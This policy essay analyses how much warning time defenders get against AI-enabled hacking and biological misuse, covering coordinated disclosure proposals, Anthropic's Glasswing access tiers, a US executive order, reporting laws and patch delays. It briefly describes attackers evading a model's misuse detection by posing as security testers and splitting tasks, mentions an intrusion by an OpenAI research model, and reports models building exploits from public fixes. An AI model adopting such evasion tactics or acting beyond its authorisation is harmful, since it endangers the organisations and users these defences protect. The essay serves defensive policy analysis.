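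Developers of closed models can sometimes get a warning of biological misuse before anyone is harmed. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are its most notable and novel and do not represent typical misuse. The cases can therefore show what some people attempt, but not how often they attempt it.

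### Waiting for demonstrated harm

A reasonable argument for waiting until someone has demonstrated harm is that forecasts and tests produce false alarms, and an organisation that pays for protection after each one has less money for other dangers. For example, OpenAI's High rating for biology is still only a precaution, so a laboratory that spent nothing extra in response might feel vindicated so far.

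Real cases also help people write better rules. A general instruction to avoid destructive submissions might have seemed sufficient until the Philadelphia incident showed Anthropic that it had to address forms. The espionage case showed that attackers would pose as security testers and split their work into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic used it to improve its detection of such attacks. Government rules written a year earlier might have focused on a model's answers to single questions and missed most of what the group did.

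The International AI Safety Report, however, describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove mistaken, but people can be harmed while a government waits for proof. The report does not claim that early action is always right. Whether to act early depends on how damaging a mistake in either direction would be.

The delay model gives a rough way to compare the two. Let q be the probability that the feared misuse is real, C the cost of protecting a whole sector, L the loss from each successful misuse and d the time needed to publish. If the danger is real, a government that waits for the first published case allows 1/p + rd more misuses than one that acts on the day attackers get access. If the danger is not real, the government that waits saves C. Acting early is cheaper on average when

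q × (1/p + rd) × L > (1 − q) × C

For the hidden intrusions, 1/p + rd is 10 + 4 = 14 intrusions. At a loss of $3 million each, waiting costs $42 million if the danger is real. Starting a $100 million programme early is then worthwhile only if the government thinks the danger is at least 70 percent likely. For a $10 million programme, the threshold is 19 percent. This assumes that the protection works, that an early programme protects against the right attack, and that the government cares only about average cost.

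It is therefore reasonable to wait for observed harm before taking expensive measures against frequent, limited losses. Waiting is a poor choice when the measures are cheap, and a worse one when a single loss could be enormous. If a biological attack would cost $100 billion and lasting protection would cost $1 billion, then under the formula it is better to act early whenever the danger is more than about 1 percent likely.

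Governments can learn how models behave outside a laboratory without waiting for a successful attack. Blocked attempts and accidents, such as the false police tip, also provide evidence and cause less harm. But most of this evidence comes from developers monitoring their own closed models. When someone tries and fails to misuse an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody else learns of the attempt.

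## Who can be warned before public release?

A developer can warn selected defenders long before anyone observes real abuse, either by telling them about a new capability or by giving them early access to the model. Defenders therefore learn at different times, and each group has its own starting date, K_i.

In the case of Claude Mythos, those dates were months apart:

| Who could use Mythos | From | Days after the announcement |
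|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | February 24, 2026 | −42 |
| About 50 partner organisations | April 7 | 0 |
| About 150 more organisations | June 2 at the earliest | 56 |
| Any security team or professional who passed Anthropic's checks | October 6 at the earliest | 182 |

The last group received a newer version, Mythos 5.1. If two groups face the same attackers, A is the same for both, and the difference between their usable windows depends only on when each could start:

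W_i − W_j = K_j − K_i

Defenders can start some protections earlier than others. A water company that joined on June 2 had at least 56 fewer days to work with Mythos than an April partner, regardless of when attackers obtained something similar. It could not search its own software with the model until June, but it could have begun disconnecting its control systems from the internet after reading the news on April 7.

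### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

Almost two years before Mythos, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a standing system for passing on such warnings. A dual-use capability, in their sense, is one that seriously threatens public safety or security, though it may also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and revised the design as they went. It works as follows:

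1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it privately to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which acts as a clearinghouse. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and what kind of danger it concerns.
3. The coordinator sends serious reports to the agency that leads on that danger. For hacking, this would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
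4. The agency checks the finding and brings together those who can act on it. They might use the model to find and repair flaws, restrict access to it, or ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders differently.

The aim is to give these defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write that this works only if hostile actors either don't know about the capability or have no access to a model that has it.

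In the paper's worked example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws so they can be fixed. A year later, a rival state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The example depends heavily on the lag being a year. If it had been four months, as AISI found for GLM-5.2, agencies that needed a year for repairs would have had a third of the time they expected.

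O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. A shorter version of the plan, the Federation of American Scientists memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, would place the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. That bureau already received reports from developers under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump later repealed it.

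Persuading people to report is harder than finding a budget. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Testers also faced legal risks, since someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may break the law by receiving them. Many employees had signed nondisclosure agreements, and independent researchers had no obvious office to report to. The plan therefore calls for legal protection, a standard form and reporting deadlines.

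### Why an ability is harder to disclose than a flaw

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details only after it is fixed.

The practice of warning makers before publishing flaws took years to establish. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, recall that researchers once published flaws without warning, makers sometimes denied the flaws existed, and companies often treated the researchers as attackers. The first coordinating centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and international standards came later.

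Warning defenders about an AI capability differs from warning them about a software flaw because nobody can patch the capability everywhere. The maker of a browser can correct one faulty piece of code and send the correction to every user, after which knowing about the flaw is no longer much use to an attacker. An AI developer can block requests to its own model, but it cannot remove the general ability to find browser flaws from a competitor's model or prevent someone from training another model that has it.

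Deciding whom to tell is also much harder for a general ability to attack software than for a flaw in one program. A guide that O'Brien and colleagues cite describes disclosure as repeatedly asking who else needs to know, until the answer is "no one". The list for a single flaw may contain the maker and a few large users, but for a general ability it includes almost everyone with a computer, and the developer has no obvious date for ending the secrecy.

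A developer can get around part of the problem by using the model to search important software for flaws, then reporting each one to the software's maker in the ordinary way. This protects against attacks that use those flaws, but it doesn't help much against an AI-written email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

### Project Glasswing's access rules

Anthropic took roughly this approach with Mythos. In *Project Glasswing*, it named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

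Most of the named partners supply technology to many other organisations. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital can install the fix even if it has never heard of Mythos. A developer that can admit only 50 organisations therefore protects more people by choosing suppliers than hospitals.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members on June 2. They came from more than 15 countries, and some worked in industries that had few members before, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

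In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them, even if the total was only 200,000. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

The next large change came on October 6, with Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The older version of this programme had given vetted security professionals Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. The new version added Mythos and divided access into three tiers, whose rules appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

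| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
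| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices the organisation controls and evidence of experience in simulated attacks. Anthropic generally keeps records of what members do with the models to look for misuse. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Everyone else can use the public models, which block most hacking work.

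Under the October rules, organizations applied for access to Mythos instead of being invited. A regional bank that Anthropic had not considered could now apply and, if all went to plan, be using Mythos through a cloud provider within about ten days. Approval takes two days, and setup takes about five more working days.

Members also receive later models, and the programme already covers Mythos 5.2. The bank may therefore be able to start using the next, more capable model on the day Anthropic makes it available to the bank's tier, without being selected again.

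### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

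Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in training is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as a mandatory licence.

Under the framework, the government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, then the public. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's lead over the partners. The order does not set how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

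An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21 but reportedly rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who favoured fewer constraints on developers.

Some defenders may be better off under the final order, which gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access instead of the draft's 90. Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and a rival releases an open-weight equivalent on day 180. If the partners have to wait out the full period, they get the model 150 days before the rival's release under the final order, compared with 90 days under the draft. The government loses up to 60 days of exclusive access, which matters most if its own systems are in the worst condition.

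A separate part of the order required a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch of this clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to July 14, 12 days past the deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence about flaws and deciding which repairs were most urgent, CyberScoop reported. In GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, experts said its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

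Gold Eagle resembles the clearinghouse in the 2024 proposal, except that it handles flaws rather than findings about what a model can do. Those findings go to the NSA and its partner agencies, which share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order provides no way for the findings to reach hospitals. It does direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance that makes defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. The order sets a deadline for the guidance but not for providing the tools.

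The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the threshold for covered models is classified. According to Fortune (2026), the list of trusted partners was also secret, and smaller developers complained that they were not being informed. The administration had still not published the framework on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to it, among other things.

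The government began to influence releases before the framework was complete. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI agreed to this under pressure, according to RANE (2026), and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, so the chosen organisations had a lead of roughly 12 days.

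The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers have little real choice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public use. OpenAI almost certainly knew this when the government made its request two weeks later. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of any law from Congress. As a result, neither developers nor defenders can reliably predict when a model will reach defenders.

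### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now require developers to tell officials about dangers, whether or not they want to:

| Law | What the developer must report | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
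| California's SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act | A model that passes a threshold of training computation | Within two weeks of passing it, or of learning that it will | The European Commission |
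| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require large developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

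Most American reporting deadlines start with an incident, and discovering an ability does not normally count as one. In California, critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model, when either leads to injury. A developer could therefore learn in the laboratory that its model finds thousands of zero-days and have no incident to report, because no one has been injured.

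California's summaries of risk from internal use come closer to an early warning, because they can cover models that the public has never heard of, but they may arrive too late. If a developer sends a summary every three months, the chance that one is due during a 42-day secret period, like that of Mythos, is slightly less than even.

The European duty can apply earliest. A company plans its computing in advance, so it often knows before training ends that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The notification shows that a large model is coming but not whether it will be good at hacking. Tech Policy Press points out that post-training can change what a model can do without crossing such a threshold. For example, Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's gains entirely to post-training.

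Reporting to an agency does not by itself warn the people at risk. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year, but it has no duty to alert organisations at risk, such as hospitals.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Hospitals can read this report, but the developer may wait until the day of release to publish it, in which case they get no head start over the model's customers.

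Officials can still use confidential reports to protect their own systems, ask questions or press a developer to restrict a model. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which fills one of the gaps O'Brien and colleagues identified. To protect everyone else, an agency would need the authority to pass on a simplified warning and someone assigned to write it.

### Objections to warning some defenders first

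A developer choosing whom to warn can easily overlook small organisations, which often have the weakest security. After the intrusion by OpenAI's research model, even Hugging Face found that safeguards stopped American models from helping with its investigation. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A small hospital under attack would be less likely to know of an alternative.

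Supporters of selective access can reply that small organisations benefit when their suppliers have early access. Anthropic has also added direct help. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in free use of its models for organisations that help open-source maintainers. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport. It conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced risk enough.

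This answers the objection for widely shared software. It does less for a hospital with badly configured accounts and a fifteen-year-old scanner whose maker has gone out of business, because no upstream partner will fix those. An early list of the most urgent jobs would probably help such a hospital more than access to Mythos.

Organisations abroad also benefit from repairs to shared software, and some joined Glasswing in June. But their direct access depends on the US government. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June export controls as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October. Foreign governments also have reason to worry, because the White House reportedly asked developers in September to make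 AISI wait for new models. Foreign defenders would therefore be unwise to plan on early access, even if they have had it before.

Another complaint is that private companies decide whom to protect. The Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital argue that no developer knows enough about every industry's equipment to choose well, so whole sectors may be missed. A company with early access can also advertise better security than a rival without it. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, how access widens, who coordinates it and who sets the terms. Comcast was not among the launch partners Anthropic named, so it has a commercial interest in those rules. But the first group included no power or water companies, which supports the concern about gaps.

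Somebody has to choose the partners, though, and a public debate about eligibility could have taken much of the time the first partners spent looking for flaws. Anthropic's October rules now cover much of what the Comcast employees asked for, but they came six months late. Letting the government choose would not necessarily be fairer. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Anthropic's choices are currently easier to challenge than the government's because the company publishes its criteria and the government does not.

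Wider access also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organisation has an independent probability ε of leaking access in a given month. The probability that at least one of n organisations does so is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

If each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance (ε) of leaking in a given month, the monthly risk of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 50 organisations, 18 percent with 200 and 86 percent with 2,000. Organisations are not equally careful, and a few unauthorised users reached Mythos on the day of its limited release. Anyone who includes more organisations should therefore expect a leak eventually.

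The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. A developer can close a stolen account, and Anthropic requires members of its programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days. Members never receive the model's weights, which Anthropic could not recall if they were stolen. A leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be worse than a leaked account, because attackers could use it without the model. News that a model can find such flaws would help them much less. A developer can therefore give hundreds of organisations access to the model, report each flaw only to the software's maker, and issue a general warning to everyone.

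Arrangements to warn defenders before release don't help if the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights without notice. The American framework does not restrict open models after release, and it relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government. A source told Axios that China does not care about such relations (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a partial counterexample. The company had trained the model to find flaws and announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights because it thought the model was so capable. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments through its own tiered programme. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. No American official had the power to require any of this, so a Chinese developer of open models can evidently have its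 own reasons to warn some defenders first.

A security company could use the two weeks to test the model and update its products, but the bank that needs five months would still be exposed for about four and a half months after the release, even if Z.ai had included it on the first day. A closed developer can extend the restriction if it finds its partners unprepared, whereas Z.ai had to get the length of its delay right before it published.

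## How much of the warning time is used up by making and installing protections?

The bank's five months are an invented response time. For software flaws, real figures now exist for most of the steps between a warning and a protected computer:

1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. A reviewer confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder tells the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the program.
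4. The maintainer writes a fix.
5. The maintainer ships the fix, so that users can get it.
6. Each user installs it.

A hospital's response time for one flaw is the sum of the steps:

R = t_find + t_confirm + t_tell + t_write + t_ship + t_install

After a general warning that AI has become good at hacking, the hospital can prepare for the last step, but it has nothing to install until others finish the first five. AI has mainly shortened the search for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20 percent of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

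### Anthropic's figures for May 2026

On May 22, about six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic described what had happened to the flaws Mythos Preview found in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. The model estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity. About one in ten was a false alarm, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

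Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a check, and Anthropic relied on the model's severity rating for those reports, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily have 90 days to respond. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the repairs and probably misses some. Finally, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

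High and critical bugs found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch, but that average includes only bugs that have been patched. Only 75 of 530 had been, so the average leaves out about six in seven.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster because they don't have to write a careful report to a stranger and wait for an answer. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

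### The dispute over the November figures

In November the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of Glasswing. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Garrity also wrote that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic's total findings had grown by almost 12,000 (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

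These numbers cover flaws of every severity, so subtracting May's 75 from November's 217 would be meaningless. The 217 is also a narrow count. Anthropic (2026) gives 629 patched flaws for the same day. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, with or without a reply, while the 217 include only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

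A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's dashboard on both dates and includes all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May version.

| Date in 2026 | Projects | Flaws reported | Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

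Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 97. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The real position is probably somewhat better. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some describe no real flaw and need no fix. Many of the reports are also recent. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed duplicates before the November count, so the two rows do not match perfectly.

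False reports still take up a maintainer's time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public since October 26 because so many arrive.

More checking before reporting would help maintainers, but it would move the delay to an earlier step. Cornelißen's own small project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 it reported. Anthropic works on a far larger scale. In October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

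Garrity also objects that few of these flaws seem to matter to attackers. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that anyone had exploited. This is a good reason not to expect thousands of imminent break-ins from the backlog, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers will do next, since zero-day attacks used to go unnoticed for months and most of the backlog is still secret.

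AI could also write the fixes, but it has not yet removed that bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Simpler flaws may be easier to fix, and stronger models have come out since, but maintainers still have to review patches they cannot trust.

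### Secrecy before the fix

People who find a software flaw customarily keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers read them. This delay makes published flaws what Anthropic calls a "lagging indicator" of what models can do. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on April 7, the day it announced Mythos, the 90 days would have ended on July 6. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a hospital that waited for such evidence would have lost three of those months.

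Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing totals early. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a code computed from the details that does not reveal them. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. This gives outsiders some protection against exaggerated claims, but a hospital cannot tell from a fingerprint which of its programs is at risk.

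Keeping a flaw secret is also getting harder. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, before a public patch existed. An attacker with similar agents may need only a hint that a repair is coming to find the flaw.

### The fix as a clue

A fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the program before and after the change. This used to take skilled people weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis.

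Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 past fixes to one component of Firefox, and it built working attacks for eight of them, the first in under an hour. They tested the component separately from the full browser, so the attacks would have needed more work before a criminal could use them.

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users can install it. For the fixes in the Anthropic study, the median wait was 19 days. Mozilla has since begun releasing updates about once a week.

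In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of that wait. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing. Someone could have lost files from their computer just by visiting a malicious page.

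The price excludes most of the preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and the attacks on the newest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore have paid far more than $1,000 for the first attack, though much less for each later one.

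The fix itself put Firefox users at risk for a time, because attackers could start when Mozilla published the change, but users could not respond until Mozilla shipped it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. That approach helps less than one might hope when a program's code is secret, because models can also work from the finished program. Xiao and colleagues had Mythos build eight full attacks from 21 Windows patches, at about $2,000 each.

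### Shorter deadlines

Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had given makers 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. In November it concluded that this timetable no longer worked. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the timetable "clearly insufficient" and considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack.

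Under its new *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The limit is 90 days now and will drop to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027.

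Shorter deadlines make evidence public sooner and put pressure on slow makers, but they also raise the chance that a flaw becomes public before an overloaded volunteer has repaired it. To allow for this, Anthropic gives a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress. Project Zero grants exceptions only when publication would probably cause very widespread harm, and has done so five times in 12 years.

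The two organisations also disagree about what should happen after a fix. Anthropic will generally withhold the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can update. Silvanovich thinks this kind of delay gives people a false sense of secrecy. The Firefox results support her view where attackers have a capable model and some money. Withholding the details may still slow down attackers who have neither.

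### From a shipped fix to an installed one

Installation is often the longest measured step. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38 percent. Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws. Its data end in October 2025, before AI caused most of the recent increase.

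The credit rating company Moody's found longer delays, with a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's and Verizon used different samples, and the Moody's data date from February 2026, so neither number exactly describes current delays.

Attackers are much faster. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). At the end of that week, an organisation at the Moody's median would still have about 80 days to go.

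Automatic updates can shorten the delay in installing patches. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service typically offers a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11.

If a fix takes two weeks to write, 19 days to ship and 87 days to install, about four months pass after the maintainer receives the report. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different kinds of software and medians and averages do not add up exactly. Four months is as long as the shortest lag that AISI measured between closed and open models, and more than half of the longest. The estimate leaves out the time needed to find and confirm the flaw, and any wait before the maintainer looks at the report. With weekly releases and installation within a week, the total would be about four weeks.

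### Protections that take longer

Owners of some equipment cannot keep to such a timetable. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial controls and medical devices, whose owners may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for the manufacturer to update the software. If the manufacturer has closed, no fix will come, and a hospital has to replace or disconnect the device. A hospital that approves large purchases once a year may wait up to 12 months for the money alone. It could disconnect the device much sooner if it can treat patients without the connection.

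Other protections depend on governments, laboratories or suppliers, and their recorded times vary widely:

| Protection | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for testing models' hacking abilities | From the executive order to the announcement that the framework was complete | 62 days |
| Suppliers' passwords and permissions | Until suppliers had corrected half of the weaknesses in Verizon's study | Nearly 8 months |
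| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine | From publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in Britain | 326 days |
| Updated US framework for screening DNA orders | From the deadline of August 2025, with the update still unfinished | More than a year late |
| EU AI Act | From the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 | 39 months |

Researchers developed the vaccine exceptionally fast and had years of work on related viruses to build on, but they still needed the virus's genetic sequence before they could design it. Unlike masks, a vaccine cannot be stockpiled before the pathogen is identified. Protecting people also took time after authorisation, because factories had to make the doses and clinics had to give them.

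Laws take even longer, and some of their requirements, such as the audits in Illinois, take effect later than the law itself. The executive order shows that a government can act within two months when it relies on existing powers and voluntary cooperation.

If a protection takes longer to make and install than the lag between closed and open models, people have to start work on it in response to a forecast, or for reasons unrelated to the new capability.

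### Defence without a specific warning

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that because nobody can forecast AI's risks reliably, society should build resilience, favouring measures that help across many possible futures. They place the main defence against misuse outside the models. Email filters and browser protections, for example, can stop a deceptive message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

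In its May update, Anthropic points to basic measures recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and records detailed enough to reveal an intrusion. Anthropic notes that these measures improve security "without depending on any single patch landing in time".

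A protection is worth buying when the chance of an attack exceeds the protection's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Existing dangers may be enough to justify general measures. For example, suppose a hospital can pay $40,000 a year for backups that would save it $1 million after an extortion attack. If it already faces a 5 percent chance of such an attack each year, the backups save $50,000 a year on average, so the hospital should buy them now, whether AI makes attacks more likely this year, in three years or never. Disease monitoring is similar, because it also detects natural outbreaks.

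The hospital's $300,000 protection, by contrast, must reduce the chance of a $3 million loss by at least 10 percentage points to be worth its price. If ordinary dangers account for only 4 of those points, the purchase depends on how much risk AI adds and when, so the hospital still needs to estimate when the AI capability will exist.

Other measures depend on knowing the threat in detail. Developers can't patch a flaw until someone finds it. Companies that screen DNA orders can check for known dangerous sequences at any time, but to block a new way of disguising an order, they have to know how it works. A hospital needs to know that the danger is serious and close before shutting down a patient portal, because the shutdown itself harms patients.

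General measures also fail against some attacks. For example, the zero-day attack that Google attributed to criminals using AI bypassed a second login step. Backups restore files that an extortionist has locked, but they cannot make stolen medical records private again. In Epoch's tests, someone who installed every Firefox update the day it came out would still have been vulnerable.

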